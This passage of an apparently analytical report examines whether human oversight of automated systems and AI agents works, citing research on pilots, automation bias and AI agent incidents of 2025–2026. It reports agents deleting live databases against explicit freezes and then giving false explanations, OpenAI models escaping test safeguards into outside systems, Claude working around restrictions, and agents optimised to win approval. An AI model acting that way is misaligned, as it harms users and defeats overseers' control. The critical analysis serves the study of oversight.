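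Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Companies also often install a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people can. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because people can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

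Operators can handle a failure that takes minutes to develop if they have good alarms and practice regularly, either on a simulator or by running the plant by hand for part of each shift. A failure that develops in seconds needs an automatic response. If no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so by this standard its staff needed an automatic cutoff more than they needed training. Bainbridge also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice, but few companies budget that way.

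### What pilots remember

Bainbridge's argument had few experiments behind it when it was published. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested part of it on 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different parts of the automation switched off. An experienced pilot sat beside each of them and followed instructions, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

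The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the guidance bars that show where to steer turned off, yet the group stayed on course almost every time. They made some speed and altitude errors, most strikingly with partial automation. During aborted landings, they missed 38% of their speed targets when they steered by the guidance bars while the computer managed engine power, but only 6% when they did everything themselves.

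The pilots' mental skills had held up much worse. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot avoided a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent that they had read off the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum safe altitude.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them.

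| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, so the problem was how they responded. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. With the airspeed fault, most pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but half set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. This fault was harder in one respect than the one on flight 447, because the false readings all agreed.

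Pilots who said their airlines gave them practice with puzzling readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Attention seemed to matter more. The experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

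Sixteen pilots are too few to prove much, and nobody had measured their skills before they started using automation. Some may never have been good at navigating without a computer. But an experiment published in 1971 also found that pilots who stopped flying for four months after training kept their hand-eye skills and lost much of the rest. If this is right, much of the advice that followed flight 447 addresses the skills that last longer. A pilot who hand-flies an arrival while the computer still navigates is mainly practising those hand-eye skills.

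### One dangerous command

Casner's pilots had to find faults without help. Many overseers instead approve or reject a machine's proposals, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

The largest recent test of this involved Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. They knew that the firm was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.)

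Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did so after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default for most subscribers. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop over a session compares different people. Still, these commands were meant to be easy to spot, which real mistakes often aren't. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the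 programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads.

### Somebody to blame

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still be useful to the company as somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the technology, which protects the technology's reputation.

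Elish's first example was Three Mile Island, where operators shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, making the accident far worse. But the control room did not show them the water level directly, and the reading they relied on was wrong. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish found the same pattern in news coverage of the flight 447 crew and of Uber's safety driver. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver but not Uber.

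Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not tell that anything had gone wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expected operators to take the blame mainly when an accident becomes public immediately. The French convictions of Airbus and Air France fit this fairly well, since a court took almost 17 years to hold the companies responsible.

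A few chosen cases cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly, and some operators deserve part of the blame. But these cases suggest one reason a company might put a person back after a failure. An operator without real control costs the company one salary and may take much of the criticism for the next failure.

Laws can create the same arrangement. A 2022 review examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found that the policies assume, without testing, that people can do this. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't. The review argued that such rules can do harm, because an agency can more easily adopt a faulty algorithm if it can point to an official who supposedly checks it. It proposed that agencies first produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then seek public approval. Policymakers do not seem to have widely adopted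 this proposal. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

### When people do catch mistakes

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of these people never had a fair chance to catch the failure. An overseer needs time to think, some information from outside the machine, recent practice at the task and the authority to stop the machine. Knight's technicians had little time or outside information, and no clear instructions about their authority to stop the system.

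Some overseers have had all four. The second pilots who took over from 51 incapacitated colleagues on US airline flights were already in the cockpit, flew regularly and had clear authority, and all of them recovered the aircraft. Michigan's agency rechecked the fraud findings that its own investigators had handled. This time it did not accept averaged wages without weekly figures from employers, and it reversed 44% of the findings. Better information and different rules evidently made a large difference, although the agency was by then also under pressure from a lawsuit.

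Approval rates in Claude Code hint at the same thing. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of plans for a whole task. A plan requires one decision instead of dozens, and users see it when they have a reason to read. Some of the difference must have other causes, since people can reject a safe plan because they want something else. The rejection rate shows that users are paying attention, but it doesn't measure how often they catch danger.

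None of these comparisons was a controlled experiment, so they can't show how much each condition contributes. They are consistent with Bainbridge, though. The successful overseers were either already doing the job or had time to redo it from the evidence, rather than waiting for a rare alarm.

### Approving an agent's work

AI agents make most of these conditions harder to meet. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user wants the task finished but is also supposed to supervise the agent. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for approval, so people start approving by reflex. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually get worse at judging it.

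Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve their actions. A tired user tends to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as success, training can favour such plans, which users then examine even less. An agent could therefore get better at getting approval without becoming safer, even if no developer intended this.

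Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but say these don't solve the problem because explanations can be wrong and no interface cures fatigue after hours of approving actions. They regard the claim that better-trained agents will need no watching as undemonstrated, and point out that training on the approvals of inattentive users could make matters worse.

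The claim about attention is well supported, notably by Anthropic's experiment. The claim that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability is less certain. Much of the evidence for it comes from developers' own accounts or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the pilots Casner studied kept some skills for years with little practice.

Cost also works against the overseer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that kill switches and rollbacks may fail against agents that act quickly and irreversibly, and that close supervision can remove the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. Users seem to have reached the same conclusion:

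- In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. At some point, 62% of users had either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.
- Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier put the approval rate for individual requests at 93%, slightly below the later 97%.
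- OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can pass requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode. By April it accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed.

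Such figures also have a more favourable reading. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that they had changed how they supervised it, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

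That is plausible, and it is probably a better use of attention than repeatedly clicking "approve". However, a user who no longer sees requests can object only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People also interrupted mostly for ordinary reasons. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical details or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow or doing too much. The data can't show how many dangerous actions these users stopped or missed.

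When a second AI model approves the requests, the approval step becomes an automatic safeguard, and it may well be a better one than the person it replaces. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Bainbridge warned about the arrangement this creates, in which people make the rare, difficult decisions after software has handled the easy ones for months.

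### Testing the overseer

An organisation that puts a person back can find out whether she is really overseeing anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a range of measures, several of which amount to tests:

| Test | Sign of a nominal overseer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | She approves most of them | She may look harder if she expects them |
| Time her reviews | They get shorter, or don't get longer for complex requests | Experience also makes people faster |
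| Track her refusals | They become rarer as the day goes on | The machine may be making fewer errors |
| Count her questions | She asks for nothing more when the stakes rise | The request may already include everything she needs |
| Check whom she works for | She benefits when the work goes through | An independent reviewer may know less about the job |
| Have her do the task without AI | She no longer can | Nobody could do some tasks at the machine's speed |

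Planted errors provide the most direct evidence of whether a reviewer catches failures. Suppose the online shop from the refund example slips 20 false claims into the 1,000 refunds its clerk reviews each week. She will catch about three if she performs like Anthropic's testers, or about 18 if she is as good as the automatic check. One week is enough to tell those two catch rates apart, but distinguishing 80% from 90% would take far more planted claims.

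Bainbridge advised against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The shop can largely avoid this loss of trust by telling the clerk that some claims are fake and revealing each one after she has decided. It also must not use the results to rank or punish staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people adjust their behaviour to what their employer measures. A clerk who knows that the shop counts refusals can easily refuse a few more good claims.

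A person can pass all six tests and still lack authority, so the organisation also needs to track what happens after she refuses. Australia's review tribunal, whose members had no stake in collecting Robodebt's debts, would probably have done well on most of the tests, but the department kept using averages that the tribunal had rejected.

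## What have AI agent incidents done to human oversight so far?

In several of the best-known AI agent failures of 2025 and 2026, the agent could act without waiting for approval, so nobody had a chance to refuse. Somebody had forbidden the action, or the company normally expected a second person to approve it, but the agent's permissions let it go ahead anyway. The companies have mostly responded by limiting what agents can access. Amazon also added a human reviewer in one place, though it denies reports of a wider sign-off rule.

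### Orders in capital letters

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. By SaaStr's count, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

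Lemkin then read in the agent's messages that nobody could restore the data, but he restored it himself. The messages also included an apology and an explanation that the agent had "panicked" when it got empty results. Such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible but false account of its behaviour, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

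The software's design explains more. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could change it at any time. His freeze was only a chat message, and though it resembled an approval step, the software did not make the agent wait for his approval.

Within three days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes. The company separated test databases from live ones and kept the agent out of the live ones by default. This automatic safeguard would have prevented the loss. The company also made old versions easier to restore and began work on a planning mode, which lets users discuss the app without the agent changing anything. This mode gives users back a little authority, but SaaStr pointed out that it would not enforce a freeze, presumably because users have to leave it to get any work done.

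Less than two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) released Agent 3, which left users with less to do, although the live data was safer by then. Agent 3 could work by itself for up to 200 minutes, compared with 20 for the previous version. It also tests the app in a browser and fixes the faults it finds, which a user might otherwise have done. Users can watch it work if they want to.

PocketOS, a software company, had a similar loss in April 2026. By the company's account, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) sent the company's hosting provider a single command that erased the live database and the backups on the same storage in nine seconds. Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. As at Replit, the rules were written instructions that the agent could read and still break.

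Evidently that deletion didn't require a person's approval, and nobody could have noticed and stopped it within nine seconds. A confirmation request might have helped if the person answering it was paying attention. A backup stored where the agent's credentials didn't work would have protected the data even if nobody was watching.

### The second reviewer at AWS

Amazon's first known agent failure involved its own coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, let Kiro change a system behind Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Kiro deleted the environment it was working in and rebuilt it. The disruption affected parts of mainland China and lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

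The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reported that Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it can release changes. In this incident, it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which someone had mistakenly made too broad. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reported that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. These accounts seem to conflict, but they could both be right if the two-person approval applied to the usual way of releasing code and the engineer's permissions let Kiro release it another way, without review. The Stack likewise says the agent accidentally bypassed approval steps.

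Amazon blamed "user error" rather than AI, arguing that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Any tool or person could be given the wrong permissions, but that doesn't explain why the agent used its permissions to delete a running service. Amazon also stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

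The company added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. This is the clearest case so far of a company requiring human approval where an agent had previously acted without it, and it is a partial return of authority. However, the reviewer approves only the access, not what the agent then does with it.

Amazon disclosed the new rule on 20 February 2026, about two months after the outage, in a statement rebutting a newspaper story (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). Without that story, the failure and the extra reviewer would probably have stayed private. Other companies may have made similar changes that nobody has reported, so the public record could understate how often human approval has come back.

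### Did Amazon order senior engineers to sign off?

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about this and other outages, and reported that it described a new approval rule. Other outlets quickly repeated the story, including Ars Technica in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon disputed most of it.

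| | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI a cause? | A "trend of incidents" had "Gen-AI assisted changes" among its features | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Must senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff? | Yes, according to the briefing note | No |
| Did anything else get stricter? | A senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" in releasing changes to the most critical parts of the shop | It updated internal guidance |
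| What was the meeting? | A "deep dive" that staff were asked to attend, though it is normally optional | A regular weekly review |

In its most direct denial, Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon also said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. The phrase "controlled friction" comes from a note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, that CNBC obtained. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares that note with the denial and concludes that AI-assisted changes were getting more scrutiny, whatever Amazon called it.

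A later report may explain part of the disagreement. NDTV, citing a Business Insider story about internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If the reset covered all changes to those systems, human- or AI-written, Amazon could truthfully deny a new rule for engineers who use AI while still requiring more people to review AI-assisted work. The contradiction over senior sign-off remains, though Treadwell may have proposed that rule and then dropped it, which is a guess.

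Unless Amazon renewed the reset after 90 days, the extra reviews only paused the removal of human oversight. They also took up staff time after Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Some engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes.

The one incident that did involve AI is evidence against the view that human approval is enough. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. The engineer had the authority to ignore that advice. A second, more senior engineer might have recognised it as outdated, which is presumably the reason for a sign-off rule.

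### Fifty agents to an engineer

In August 2026, eight months after a Kiro agent caused an incident, Amazon made it easier to leave agents alone. It released Kiro Crew, a system for running several Kiro agents at once. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026), the agents can investigate incidents, sort support tickets and monitor proposed code changes "without active supervision".

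In October, Terkowitz (2026) published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's software engineers. It expressed certainty that AI would be at the centre of software engineering, and urged anyone who had not yet brought it into their daily work to do so as soon as possible. Terkowitz works in the stores division, which had the March outages. The memo warned against judging engineers by how much AI they use or how much code they produce, because both measures can raise costs and complexity. It presented this warning as good management, not as a response to the outages.

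In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, said that one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at a time. The agents plan the work, write the code, review it, fix it and submit it. Kam described the engineer's job as organising the work so that each agent can run "with as little interruption as possible". An engineer who divided an eight-hour day equally among 50 agents would have less than ten minutes for each.

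People on Kam's team still make the design decisions, and they look more closely at the ones that would be hard to undo. The refund shop applied the same idea with its $100 threshold. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on knowing in advance which decisions will be hard to undo. Kiro's work on Cost Explorer may have looked easy to undo until the agent deleted the environment.

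Even so, AWS may well still require peer review for production access. A company can have a person approve access to its live systems while automating most of the work before that point, including the first code review.

### What banks did after the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 was mainly a failure of containment. Experimental models got past the safeguards around a test and into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and other organisations. Nobody had approved this, but an approval step at Hugging Face or the other outside organisations could not have stopped an agent that was not theirs.

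The incident affected companies that had no part in it. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which relied on unnamed banking and industry sources, reported in November that several banks had set up teams to examine their own systems. Some were separating agents from critical systems, restricting the agents' credentials and isolating test environments from day-to-day banking. One source said banks were also limiting how long agents can run, keeping passwords and records out of the agents' reach, and preparing backup plans in case they had to shut one down.

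Nearly all of these are automatic safeguards. A limit on running time, for example, stops an agent whether or not anyone is watching. The limit could also serve as an approval step if a person had to check the agent's work before restarting it, but a bank can just as easily let software restart it.

The backup plans strengthen human authority by making an agent easier to stop. A manager who can stop an agent only by stopping a service that customers rely on will hesitate. Pilots of the 737 MAX faced a similar tradeoff, because the surest way to stop MCAS also disabled their own electric trim. If the bank can carry on without the agent, a manager can stop the agent without interrupting service.

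Even before July, US supervisors were asking banks about human oversight and kill switches for AI. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that they were using existing rules on risk and consumer protection instead of writing new ones. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests they had reason to ask, although its figure covers AI models in general, not only agents. The OpenAI incident therefore probably sped up changes that supervisors already wanted. One of Reuters' sources also described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models, which would be a slowdown in automation, but the only evidence for it is that person's account.

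Banks have been stricter with other people's agents. They were already blocking outside agents from entering customers' accounts and making transactions, but *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that unvetted agents were still getting in. It named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. When a block works, customers have to move their money themselves. This keeps the task in human hands, but mostly by preventing a handover to agents that had barely begun.

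### Developers, auditors and regulators

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

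The suspension takes a capability away from the agent without giving anyone a decision to make. Tests on a closed network also reveal less about how an agent behaves on an open one, so Anthropic will probably want to restore the access at some point, perhaps with better monitoring. The suspension is best described as a pause until Anthropic says otherwise.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The underlying commitments are voluntary.

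These teams and auditors will hold real posts, but their job is to examine the company. An auditor who visits after the fact has no say over an agent's next command. Similarly, Knight Capital's chief executive signed a yearly certificate without seeing an order. Auditors could still help indirectly, for example by finding permissions that nobody intended an agent to have. Such a check might have prevented the Cost Explorer outage.

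The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has had the power to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider, but some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing.

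The Commission has the most power of these authorities to force a change. When California used similar power against Waymo, people went back behind the wheel for the company's freeway tests. The Commission has not yet ordered anything comparable for AI agents.

| Response | Type | Does a person decide what an agent may do? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit separates test and live databases | Automatic safeguard | No |
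| Replit's planning mode | Partial return (authority) | Yes, by choosing when to let it act |
| AWS requires peer review for production access | Human approval; partial return (authority) | Before access, but not for each action |
| Amazon's stores division requires two reviews, reportedly for 90 days | Human approval; a pause unless renewed | Yes, when a change is ready for release |
| Banks limit agents' access, credentials and running time | Automatic safeguard | No |
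| Banks plan for shutting an agent down | Partial return (authority to stop) | Only in an emergency |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Pause, enforced by an automatic safeguard | No |
| US safety teams and auditors | Oversight of companies | No |
| Planned EU investigations | Nothing ordered yet | No |

Only the two Amazon measures add a person who must approve an agent's work before it takes effect, and Amazon has not confirmed the second. This count is crude because the measures differ so much in reach. Separate databases protect every Replit customer who uses them, while a review rule protects only the systems it covers, and only if the reviewers read what they approve. Evidence from Claude Code's permission requests suggests that many reviewers would approve work without reading it.

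### Are firms less willing to let agents act alone?

The best sign of a wider change comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveyed businesses in July and August 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let some changes go live with only automated tests, or were building towards this within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

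These changes are large for one month, and the samples were small. August's survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 22 worked for organisations with no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on roughly 118 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

VentureBeat surveyed readers and panel members who chose to take part, so its samples weren't random. The July and August groups were also separate, so the survey can't show that any particular firm changed its mind. People with the final say over buying AI made up 53% of the August group, compared with 44% in July. Plumb checked whether this difference explained the fall and found a steeper fall among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

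Other differences between the groups could still matter. Over the same month, the share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59%. Businesses rarely adopt new software that fast, so it is more likely that the August respondents worked for rather different organisations. If so, that difference may also explain some of the apparent caution.

The 56% also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of the organisations with agents already let some low-risk changes through without human review, and another 24% were building towards it. If most of the fall came from abandoned plans, it would be a pause in operator removal, because people kept an approval role they were about to lose and few regained one.

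The survey did not establish a cause. Ordinary failures are at least as plausible an explanation as the Hugging Face incident, which became public in July. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Having to apologise to customers may be reason enough for a manager to keep a reviewer.

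Organisations are still using agents despite caution about releases. About 84% of the August survey respondents worked for organisations that use autonomous agents, though readers of a technology site are probably keener on agents than most people. Individual programmers were also giving agents more freedom. For example, many Claude Code users switched off permission requests.

The two trends are compatible. A programmer can let an agent work unattended all afternoon while the employer still requires someone to approve the result before customers see it. That person then has to judge an afternoon's work all at once, possibly from fifty agents.

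Firms that plan to keep human approval as agents produce more work will need more reviewers, or more of their reviewers' time. VentureBeat asked respondents which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, and 31% chose human review in July. In August, the share who said they would keep human approval was twice as high as in July, but the share who expected spending on human review to grow most was 30%.

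## Should a worse agent failure be expected to restore oversight?

The agent failures at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon caused losses of data, time and money but no deaths, and companies have mostly responded to such failures by limiting what agents can access. Someone who expects accidents to bring back human operators can reply that these failures were too mild to test the idea. An agent failure that killed people or emptied thousands of bank accounts might prompt a much larger response.

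### When disasters change policy

Political scientists call a disaster that forces a problem onto the government's agenda a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Thomas Birkland's usual definition. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms an identifiable place or group or suggests that such harm is coming, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Problems, ready-made solutions and political moods normally develop separately, and a disaster gives advocates a short time to connect them.

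A bad enough agent failure could easily count as a focusing event. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. The standard example of one that led to reform is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

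In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland called his original theory too mechanistic. An event may change nothing, or it may only break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. The hijackers of September 2001 got weapons past airport checkpoints and entered cockpits through doors that didn't lock. Lawmakers addressed both weaknesses, but they also took up a wide range of older ideas about aviation security, and supporters of the Patriot Act had wanted many of its provisions for years.

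After an agent disaster, lawmakers will probably turn to existing proposals. At the moment, those are mostly for incident reporting, outside audits and better containment. A rule requiring a person to approve certain actions would need a draft and advocates before the disaster.

An industry also tries to get its own explanation of a failure accepted over others. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry presented the accident as a success, telling Congress that its layers of protection had worked. An AI company could say the same if its monitors caught an agent halfway through an attack.

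### What people do after watching an algorithm err

Experiments on individuals support the expectation more directly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In one, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted the class percentile that real business students had achieved. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants first saw feedback on 15 of the model's predictions, on 15 of their own, on both, or on neither. They then chose whether the model or their own judgement would determine a bonus of up to $10.

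People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task, and nearly twice as large in another task about airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, people who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make errors, chose it less often than those who had not. Among participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model outperform the human, but most of the whole group still chose the human. In the 361-person study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

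This work is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, so it bears on what happens after an agent fails. Researchers often cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, but *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that this is a misreading.

A manager who has just watched an agent delete a database may well react like these participants. But the participants could switch to a human for free, while a company would have to hire one. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that the aversion may be strongest in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. The executives who decide whether to keep an agent are rarely the people whose work it took over, so they may trust it again sooner.

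### Hopes for a warning shot

AI safety writers have a similar expectation about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A "warning shot" is a public failure of this kind that stops short of catastrophe. In the online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one commenter argues that catching an AI blatantly trying to subvert security measures and escape would be warning enough. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such failures are more plausible than early writers on AI safety assumed, partly because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might try something dangerous and bungle it.

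The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came fairly close to the commenter's description. The reported responses have been substantial, but none requires people to approve agents' actions.

### Why a software fault usually gets a software fix

One reason not to expect a worse failure to restore oversight is that, as DeLeo and colleagues note, the way people frame a disaster narrows the remedies they consider. After the 737 MAX crashes, for instance, Boeing mainly repaired the faulty software. If an agent deletes a database because its credentials allowed it to, the obvious remedy is to restrict the credentials. A company will add a human reviewer only if it decides that the lack of one was the problem, and even then a second AI model may look cheaper and better.

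The response to a failure also depends on the powers of whoever responds. Birkland found that after school shootings, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else, but Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were easy to legislate. A regulator that can demand reports from AI developers but can't set a bank's staffing will probably respond to an agent failure by demanding reports.

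Competition is another obstacle. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers of human-level AI in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts everyone equally, whoever causes it. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and each developer subtracts 20 for the risk of disaster, leaving payoffs of 80 and −20. If a frightening accident raises the deduction to 50, the payoffs fall to 50 and −50, but the gap is still 100, so the pressure to win doesn't change. The accident can even speed up the race if each developer believes it is safer than its rivals. An accident like this helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the damage.

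This argument is much weaker for ordinary agent failures, because they don't hurt all companies equally. If a shop's agent pays false refunds, only that shop loses money. It then has a good reason to add a check, but its competitors may carry on without one. Waymo, for instance, kept expanding after Cruise closed.

Unlike Washington's Metro, a company that has cut its reviewers may also have no trained people to bring back, and new ones need time to learn its systems. Still, large firms can find people quickly when they want to. Forlini (2026), in *AI is driving a wave of system patches*, reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing security flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed.

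### How little control people ask for

People may also return to a flawed algorithm if they are given a little control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) again let participants choose between their own forecasts and a model's, and told them the model's average error. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

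| Task | Participants | Chose the model when they could not alter it | Chose it when they could |
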